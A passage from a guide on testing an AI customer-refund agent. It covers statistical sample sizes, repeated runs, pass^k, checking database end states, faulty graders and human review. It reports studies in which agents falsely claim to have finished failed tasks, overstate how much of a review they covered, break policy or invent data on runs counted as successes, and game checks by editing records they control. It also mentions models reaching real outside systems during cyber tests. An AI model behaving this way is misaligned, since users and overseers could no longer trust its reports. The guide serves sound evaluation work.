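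Under the stricter rule, an agent that is only slightly better than the pass mark will probably fail unless the test is large. An agent whose true rate is 96% has about one chance in eight of passing with 400 requests. To give it an 80% chance, the shop would need about 3,500 requests. For the same chance, an agent with a true rate of 97% would need about 850, and one with 98% about 350. The number depends mainly on how far the agent's true rate is above the pass mark, so no single sample size is right for every test.

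Reference answers take the most work. If two staff members each spend five minutes on a request, 400 requests take about 67 hours and 3,500 take about 580. A small shop may reasonably use a few hundred cases to catch a bad agent before release, then collect the remaining evidence during a limited live trial. It should then report the result as "96%, with an interval from 93.6% to 97.5%", not as proof of 95%. NIST observes that some benchmark reports omit error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty.

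Small groups need their own calculation. The specification requires at least 90% correct among lost parcels. In the random sample, the agent got 27 of 32 right, which gives an interval from about 68% to 93%, so its true accuracy could be well below the minimum or above it. Even 32 correct out of 32 would give an interval that starts at 89.3%, so the random sample alone could not have shown that the agent met the criterion. With the 168 extra cases included, the agent got 170 of 200 right. The interval now runs from about 79% to 89%, which is entirely below 90%, so the agent fails. Either the developer has to improve how the agent handles lost parcels, or the shop has to keep staff handling them.

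The shop hopes never to see some failures, such as the agent paying a known fraudster. Even if the agent makes no such payment in 300 test cases, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so a higher rate would be unlikely to produce this result. By the rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

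An upper limit of 1% is not very reassuring. It would allow 100 such payments a month if the 300 cases were ordinary requests, or one success in every 100 attempts if they were all attempted frauds. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and if even one fails, 3,000 are no longer enough. This is why the specification relies on the payment code rather than testing to prevent double payments.

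### Running the same case several times

Because an agent's results vary between runs, the shop should run at least some cases more than once. But runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than the same number of runs of different requests. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this tendency. It is 1 if all runs of each request have the same result, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different requests.

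When each request is run *m* times, the equivalent number of independent trials is the total number of trials divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same request. If the shop runs 100 requests five times each and finds a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 trials give as much information as about 167 independent ones. Repeating the same 100 requests more times could never raise that number above 200. Running 500 different requests once each would give the full 500, but staff would have to settle five times as many reference answers.

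This calculation assumes that the shop wants to know about future requests, not just the 100 in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates the two, defining benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them.

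Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate but very different margins of error. If the agent succeeds in 75% of the 500 trials, the variance of a single result is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of this variance comes from differences between requests and half from variation between runs of the same request. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, because the requests are fixed. The standard error is √(0.094/500), which gives a 95% margin of ±2.7 percentage points. For generalised accuracy, the shop must also account for the 100 requests being a sample. The standard error becomes √(0.094/100 + 0.094/500), and the margin grows to ±6.6 points.

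A vendor that reports 75% ± 2.7 may therefore have correctly calculated the interval for benchmark accuracy, when the shop needs the one for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A vendor can also report an interval that is too wide. The simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

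Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). When the mixed model fitted the data well, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

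The method also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, the shop has reason not to test only the requests that staff guess will be hard for the agent.

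Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how consistently models answer each question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results on the penguin problems than on the fallacies, but the penguin results varied more from one question to another.

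### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures show this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, each averaged over the tasks. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p* and its attempts are independent, then for that task pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* and pass^k is *pᵏ*.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of trials. Agent C has a 75% chance of succeeding on each task, while Agent D always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

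| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Agent D | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For refunds, Agent D is easier to manage, because staff can take over the kinds of request it always fails on. But both agents will make the same number of wrong decisions a month. The average success rate is still the right basis for estimating that number, so a test report should include it alongside pass^k.

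Evaluators can estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, there are ten possible sets of three runs, and four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% pass rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

This counting works only when *k* is no larger than the number of runs. For larger values, a few lucky runs can lead to a very large error. A system with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 59% chance of passing five runs out of five. An evaluator who then assumes the success rate is 100% would predict that 60 successes in a row are certain, when the chance is about 0.2%.

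*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to estimate how success rates are distributed over all the tasks and then calculate pass^k from that distribution. With ten runs per task, this reduced the average error in pass^60 from 11.95 percentage points to 4.89. The plain method did better on two of the datasets when *k* was no larger than the number of runs. The shop wants pass^3 and can afford five runs, so it doesn't need the more complicated method.

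### How reliable current agents are

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The other was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline tasks. In these, an agent talks to simulated customers and changes bookings or issues refunds.

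The evaluation used twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, which produced a wide gap between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k attempts). Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching the same task.

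Results can vary between runs even with the temperature set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting for every model that allowed it and still found variation, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing loads on the servers. A deployer therefore can't assume that fixing the settings makes one run enough.

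Most agents performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Many were more sensitive to rewording, though the latest models did modestly better. This weakness matters for a refund agent, because its customers will describe the same broken kettle in hundreds of ways.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration measures whether the ratings match the results. For example, a well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Discrimination matters more to the shop, which might want to send the agent's least confident decisions to staff.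 An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which requests to send.

On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. The shop sets a separate limit on wrong payments for the same reason.

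Twenty-six tasks are very few. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, the 130 runs per model would carry only as much information as about 43 independent runs, too few to rank models with similar scores. Five runs per task also make erratic agents look steadier than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on each task should have a consistency of 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. The researchers also tested each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and they used a language model to judge violations. The broad finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is more secure than any single model's score, since it rests on 15 models and two quite different benchmarks.

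Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single run cannot measure consistency. The NIST draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that reports specify whether a person will review the agent's work. An agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant to someone who checks each result, but inadequate when nobody does.

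The shop could thoroughly test the system by running all 400 requests five times, which takes 2,000 runs. It could instead use 800 runs by running all 400 once for the main score and a random 100 of them four more times to check consistency. Neither plan needs extra reference answers.

### Checking the test itself

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because an earlier study by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for every kind of agent, and calibration improved most noticeably among the reliability measures. An agent that is justifiably confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Since nearly half the tasks in a widely used benchmark were faulty, a team that writes its own test in two weeks should expect to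 find errors too.

Two trials will expose many of the faults in the test cases. In the first, a member of staff works through some cases by hand in the test environment, taking the correct action each time. Every case should pass, and any that fails has a fault in its answer, its records or its grading. In the second, the shop runs a dummy agent that does nothing. A correct refusal leaves the payment ledger unchanged, so a grader that checks only the ledger will pass the dummy on every refusal case. This result shows the shop that the grader must also check the message to the customer.

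The environment also has to return to its starting state between runs. If the first run pays a refund and the payment stays in the test ledger, the agent will rightly refuse to pay again in the second run. The grader will count this as a failure, making the agent look inconsistent. Notes left by a successful run can also help the next one succeed. Shuffling the cases is an easy way to find such faults, because a sound test should give about the same score in any order.

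Next, the shop should compare the test environment with the real one. A test copy of the carrier's tracking service may respond instantly and never fail, while the real service is slow on Monday mornings and sometimes returns an empty record. If the test never includes an empty record, a perfect score is no evidence that the agent will handle one properly.

Finally, the test has to stay inside its limits. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. NIST, NSA and CISA, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), advise organisations to test and attack their own controls before relying on them. (The NSA and CISA are US security agencies.)

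A refund agent is much less dangerous, but a test that reaches the live payment system would send real money to people whose requests the shop settled months ago. The shop should not give the test agent live passwords or payment keys. Before the first run, an engineer should try to make a payment and send an email from inside the test environment, and confirm that neither leaves it.

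## State verification: checking what the system actually changed

When judging whether an agent's run succeeded, the best evidence is usually in the records its actions affect. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the evidence on agents that act on software, people and machines. They conclude that verification has to compare the observed state with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute.

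### The procedure

Before the agent starts, the shop saves the records that the task could affect. Otherwise, if the order shows a refund afterwards, the agent might have issued it, or a member of staff might have paid it that morning.

Next, the shop writes down which conditions must hold when the task is over and what must stay as it was. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by agents, lists the changes that each task may legitimately make, and its comparison treats every other change as unauthorised. Listing the kinds of damage to look for would not be enough, because an agent can always cause a kind that nobody listed. To avoid false alarms, the comparison matches rows by their permanent identifiers and ignores columns such as timestamps, which differ on every run. The rules for permitted changes must also identify records by properties that the task does not change. If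 a rule allows changes to "orders marked delivered" and the agent marks one of those orders refunded, the rule no longer covers that order, and the comparison reports damage that never happened.

After the run, the shop reads the records through a channel the agent doesn't control. Its helpdesk system may have a refund status field, but the agent fills it in, so it only repeats the agent's own report. The payment processor's ledger, read with a separate read-only password, is independent evidence. When there are several copies of a record, the instructions for phone agents in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) recommend the one a user of the data would read, such as a service's response, over the underlying database row. For a refund, the processor's record therefore counts for more than the shop's own copy.

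Code can usually do the comparison, and it should compare values as well as the number of changes. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), two imports of 200 customers differ in one customer's name, so counting the added rows can't tell them apart. Exact matching is too strict for tasks with several acceptable end states. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated office and personal tasks, has a language model compare the agent's database changes with a human expert's and judge whether the agent's are adequate. This handles more kinds of task, but the shop would then have to check the model's judgement too.

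Finally, the shop accepts the result, undoes it or passes it to a person. The choice depends on how serious the difference is and whether anybody can reverse it. *No Task Fails Every Time* puts a corrupted label in the lowest of three classes and a deleted record or an email sent to an outsider in the highest. Undoing a change is a new action that can also go wrong, so it needs its own check.

The comparison itself can be faulty. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) injected known damage into every type of database it used and confirmed that its comparison found the damage before testing any agent. It compared permissions, settings and retention periods as well as data, since an agent can leave every order intact and still give an account rights it should not have. An engineer at the shop can likewise delete one refund in the test ledger, double another, send a third to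 the wrong card, and confirm that the comparison flags all three.

### One refund, checked

Suppose a customer paid 65 for a kettle (45) and a set of mugs (20). The kettle arrived broken, and the customer writes 12 days after delivery to ask for its price back. The correct outcome is one refund of 45.

| Record | Before the run | Required after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on this order | None | Exactly one |
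| Amount | – | 45, in the currency of the purchase |
| Account | Card used for the purchase | Refund goes to the same card |
| Order status | Delivered | Partly refunded |
| Refund request | Open | Closed, with the refund's reference number |
| Everything else about the order and the customer | As saved | Unchanged |

The amount needs its own row because the payment code only blocks refunds above the order total. It would let through a refund of 65, which is 20 too much.

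Card refunds take days to settle. A check that runs a minute after the agent finishes will often find the refund listed as pending, which is neither a pass nor a failure. The shop should accept it provisionally and check again after, say, five working days. If the customer has closed the card, the payment will bounce and the case will go to staff. While the payment is pending, the shop can tell the customer that it has sent the refund, but not that the refund has arrived.

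Suppose the connection fails just after the processor has paid the refund. The agent receives an error instead of a confirmation, so it tries again, gets a confirmation, and tells the customer that it has refunded 45. Each step looks sensible in the transcript, but the customer has received 90. This run would pass a check for "a refund of 45 to the right card" and would fail only if the check required exactly one refund.

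The specification requires the payment code to block second payments, but the code can do this only if it has a record of the first. If it writes that record after the processor replies, the lost reply leaves it without one. The usual remedy is to create a unique reference before the first attempt and send it with every attempt, so that the processor detects the repeat and doesn't pay again.

These checks take little enough compute to run on every case, which matters because the faults are rare. Suppose the agent reports 6,000 refunds in a month, but the ledger has no payment for 36 of them and two payments for 24. Code can compare all 6,000 reports with the ledger. An employee who checked 200 refunds at random would have about a 30% chance (0.994²⁰⁰) of finding none of the missing payments.

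Poor timing could still make the check useless. If 2% of refunds take the processor more than an hour to list, a check after one hour will flag about 120 good refunds along with the 60 faulty ones. Staff who find that two-thirds of the flags are false will soon stop reading them carefully. Checking the flagged refunds again the next day removes most of the false alarms.

### Tests, live conditions and confirmation

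State checks are easiest to use when grading tests. The shop owns the test database, nobody else is changing it, and staff have already decided the right answer to each request, so code can compare the whole database with the state a correct run would leave. A mismatch means the agent either made the wrong decision or failed to carry out the right one.

In live service, the shop can also check the conditions for an action just before the agent takes it. Several minutes may pass between the agent reading the order and paying the refund, and in that time a member of staff may refund the same customer by telephone. The payment code should therefore lock the order, look it up again, and hold the lock until the payment is complete. Without the lock, two processes can both find no refund and both pay.

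*Beyond Approved Actions* describes a stricter check for changes to a database. The validator works out what the approved task should produce, then runs the agent's command inside a transaction (a group of changes the database can still cancel) and compares everything that changed with the approved result. In one test, an automatic rule hidden in the database altered an unrelated table whenever the agent's command ran. The command itself was unchanged, so a reviewer who read only the command would have found nothing wrong. The comparison exposed the extra change, and the validator cancelled the transaction. A card payment can't be cancelled like this once the processor has it, but the shop could do something similar by holding refunds in a queue and releasing each one after its check.

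After the agent acts, the check confirms that the action had the intended result. A live request has no reference answer, so the check can only find payments that don't match the agent's decision or that break the shop's fixed limits. If the customer dropped the kettle and the agent paid anyway, the ledger will show one refund of 45 to the right card. The check will pass, and the shop will have to find the wrong decision by other means.

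### How three benchmarks grade end states

Public benchmarks for agents have used state checks for several years, and their designs are worth copying. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds telecom tasks to τ-bench, which covers airline and retail customer service. A language model plays the customer. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run passes only if the database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything essential, so an agent that cancels the right booking but never mentions the fee fails.

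In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has tools as well. A customer whose phone has no mobile data can look at the status bar or turn off airplane mode, and the agent can only fix the problem by giving the customer instructions. The grader then tests conditions such as "the service is connected" on the simulated phone. Barres and colleagues build each task from small faults, each with a function that causes it, a function that repairs it and a condition that shows the repair worked. Software confirms that each task fails until the last repair is made and then passes, which tests the grader on both outcomes before any agent attempts the task.

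In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), each of the 750 tasks has several hand-written conditions, and the final database must meet them all. Any sequence of actions that leads to the right state will pass, which is the main advantage over comparing the agent's steps with a reference solution.

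*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use a whole computer by mouse and keyboard. It restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, opens the files and programs that the task needs, and lets the agent work. Afterwards, software outside the virtual machine retrieves the relevant files and settings and runs a script written for that task. To grade "delete Amazon's cookies", for example, the script reads the browser's cookie data. The original 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, which gives an idea of how much work it takes to check results that are spreadsheets, images and system settings instead of rows in one database.

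Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the needed feature. The agent passes these tasks by reporting that it can't do them. The shop's test should include such tasks too, but the shop should report their results separately, because an agent that called every task impossible would score about 8% on OSWorld.

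### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Because τ²-bench checks the state, researchers can compare what agents said with what they did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used 9,876 graded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani labelled a failed run a false success if the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action and did not admit failure there.

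| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the airline and retail tasks, about one run in ten ended with a customer who wrongly believed the problem was solved. Among failed runs, the share that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but the reasoning Advani read tended to contain explanations of why the action should have worked, without checks of whether it had.

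Advani assigned the labels by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed". People who read 200 of the labelled failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels. However, a phrase search doesn't show whether the reported action took place, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund it should have refused may also count as a false success. The totals are probably a fair guide to how often customers get a misleading ending, but a rougher guide to how often agents invent actions.

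Advani found only 15 false successes in telecom, the only domain in the study where the simulated customer can look at the phone and report that it still doesn't work. That check may explain the low figure, but the tasks differ in other ways too. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the simulated customers' conversations in the older retail tasks, compared with 16% in telecom. Advani therefore presents the result as an observation and doesn't claim that the customer's check caused it. Still, the shop can easily show customers the processor's real refund status on their order page, which gives those waiting for a refund a chance to notice that it is missing.

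#### Can another model spot false success in the transcript?

Advani also had five language models read 295 runs and judge whether each agent had finished its task, and scored the judges by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

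The best score any judge reached under the instructions Advani tried was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did no better when it had the full task specification. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, and they rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. All five judges were older than the best models now available, so a current model might do better, but it would still be reading an account of the database rather than checking the database itself.

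Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. However, the classifiers relied on each domain's vocabulary, and their AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse. An organization that wanted such a classifier would need some labelled cases of its own.

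If staff reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani reports that the best judge would catch only 13% at the same review rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published percentages imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can't catch more than 22% of them. The AUROC figures don't depend on how common false successes are, and they support the weaker conclusion that the classifiers were clearly better.

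A classifier may be useful where software can't read the records. For the refund agent, the comparison with the ledger takes less work than either method and establishes whether the refund was issued.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field at the end of each run, so the labels don't depend on wording. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit claim. False success therefore also occurs outside conversation. However, the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of the rate for current models.

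### Agents that check their own work

A natural response is to tell the agent to check the records itself before it finishes. Most agents already do something like this. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment, and graded it with the official test. This let them compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

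The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they caught. Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, 51.5% were correct.

That last figure depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. The other rates imply that only about a third of the first solutions were correct. If the refund agent got 90% of cases right at first and its self-checks worked equally well, about 95% of the cases that passed would be correct. Nearly 400 wrong cases a month would still pass, too many for the shop to treat a pass as confirmation. Self-checking is still worth having, since Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last.

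Newer models still claim to have completed tasks they failed, at least with robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. The researchers judged success by the physical result and didn't tell the agents their verdict. Claude claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%.

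The final camera images often showed that the task had failed. When Bai and colleagues gave these images to a judge model that had not done the task, it recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model in a new session. The models had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. A separate check of the end state can therefore help even without a better model, though these results come from one kind of task.

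Checking each action separately helped much less. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. With these checks, the robot reported completion in 81.2% of its failed attempts, down from 87.5%, and its success rate did not change. A robot can place every block successfully and still build the wrong house, and a refund agent can get a confirmation from every tool it calls and still pay the customer twice.

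In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a more careful judge could make up for missing evidence. Their agent made repeated changes meant to improve results with simulated users it couldn't reach. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no improvement or made the results worse. A strong judge read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things worse. The same judge didn't make this mistake on a different task, where success was visible in the text itself. This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, and other agents may behave differently, but it fits the larger studies, in which judges did badly when they couldn't see the evidence they needed.

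### When the grader is wrong

State checks contain mistakes, like any other software. Anthropic reports in its January 2026 guide that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results couldn't be repeated exactly. Fixing these faults and using a less restrictive harness raised the score to 95%. The same guide describes tasks from the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

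Graders also pass bad work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests for a fault much like the double refund. The researchers repeat one action in a correct run and see whether the benchmark's own grader still passes the run. Because some applications harmlessly ignore a repeated request, a separate check counts the rows that the run added, changed or removed. In 33 of the AppWorld runs that passed, the repeat had added no counted change, so the researchers didn't count those passes as confirmed grader faults. The shop can run the same test by repeating the payment call from a correct refund in the test environment and confirming that its check fails the run.

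Even popular benchmarks can contain many errors. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* review found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate Epoch AI does not consider unusual. The errors included wrong answer keys, graders that were too strict or too lax, and severely ambiguous instructions. Another 10% of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the right answer can change after the grader is written. XLANG, which created OSWorld, had about ten people spend two months on more than 300 reported problems before it released a corrected version in July 2025. According to its *OSWorld* page, XLANG has since replaced that version with OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret an OSWorld score.

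Anthropic advises reading transcripts, especially of failures, and being suspicious of any task that an agent never passes in many attempts, because a broken task is a more common cause than an incapable agent. Teams should also read some transcripts of passes, since reading only failures will miss tasks that were marked as passed even though the agent didn't do them correctly.

### Right result, wrong procedure

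Even a perfect check of the end state doesn't show how the agent got there. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) describe the reverse of false success, which they call "corrupt success": the agent reaches the correct state but breaks a rule or misleads the customer along the way.

One study ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the transcripts as a judge, looking for actions that broke the policy, false statements about the policy, claims of actions the agent never took, invented data such as prices, ignored requests, and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs recorded as successes had at least one such violation.

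| | Recorded success | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% |

The stricter measure reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in retail. It also lowered GPT-5's score for succeeding in all four runs of a retail task (pass^4) from 58% to 24%. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action the customer had agreed to but never carried it out, while Mistral made arithmetic errors when calculating refunds.

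These percentages call for some caution. The measure gives a slightly inaccurate remark about the policy the same weight as an unauthorised cancellation, and many of the violations were in what the agents said. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have favoured it. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, so false positives were rare, but this check couldn't reveal violations that the judge had missed. The three models are also no longer the newest. Even with these limitations, the share of hidden violations is well above zero.

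They found faults in the benchmark too. Some tasks left out legitimate alternatives, so one grader accepted what the agent had done while the database comparison rejected it. In other cases, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent had no chance to act, and the run passed by accident because the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

Anthropic advises against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. But its own sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. The shop should likewise let the agent choose its route but require the few steps that matter even when the outcome is correct. Verifying identity is one of them, because an agent that skips it may refund the right customer in a test but will eventually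 send someone's money to a stranger.

### Meeting the check and missing the purpose

An agent can also pass a check without demonstrating the skill it was meant to test. OSWorld is meant to measure how well agents use graphical programs, but Epoch AI found that an agent could solve about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone and rely heavily on Python scripts for another 30%. The final files are correct, which may be enough for a user who only wants the spreadsheet. But the score is weaker evidence than it appears that the agent can operate an old accounting program that has only a graphical interface.

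The shop's live check has a worse gap. It compares reported refunds with payments, so an agent that refuses every request will never fail it. A developer who adjusts the agent to reduce mismatches could make it refuse more requests without noticing. The shop should therefore never use the mismatch rate alone to measure quality. It should report the rate next to the share of valid claims that the agent pays, which it has to estimate from cases with reference answers.

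It also helps to check records that the agent can't edit directly. If the agent can write to the order status and the check reads that status, the easiest way to pass is to change the status without paying anyone. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, because a developer keeps whichever version of the prompt passes most often.

### Work that leaves no state to inspect

Many tasks change no record. If an agent reviews a contract and reports no problems, the database is the same whether it read every page or none. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues studied such tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), using a test called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job were small enough to fit in the model's context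 window, and the agent had to report how much it had covered.

There was no end state to check, so the researchers used the log of tool calls, which is written by the surrounding software rather than the agent. They counted a file as read if the agent received even one line unique to that file. By this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because they explicitly claimed full coverage (52.8%) or because they didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

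Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the files. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further copies of a model that each take part of the job) led to more complete reviews, but it did not make agents more honest about the reviews they left incomplete.

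These rates come from only five jobs. The researchers chose large collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they adjusted the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Agents with a short, simple file to read will probably do much better. But developers have also seen the problem in their own tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (published accounts of a model's tests and risks) for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". According to the card for Opus 5, the model may also pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

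When the refund agent refuses a refund, the payment check has almost nothing to examine. The tool log can show whether the agent opened the order, the carrier's record and the customer's photograph of the kettle before it refused, and the shop should fail any refusal that skipped one of them. But somebody has to look at the photograph to judge whether it supports the agent's conclusion, because the log can't show that.

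## Output review by people

Judging a refusal from the customer's photograph takes staff time. If experienced staff studied all 10,000 cases a month this closely, the shop would save little by using an agent. So the shop has to choose which outputs people review, and whether the review happens before or after the customer gets an answer.

### Four review designs

Staff can approve every output before release, review only the outputs that a rule marks as risky, or check a random sample afterwards. The shop can also rely on customers to complain. To compare these designs, suppose the agent makes 300 wrong refusals and 200 wrong payments a month, an error rate of 5%, and reviewers notice 60% of the errors in the cases they review. The risk rule marks 1,500 requests, which contain half of the errors. A third of the wrongly refused customers complain, and staff correct all of those cases.

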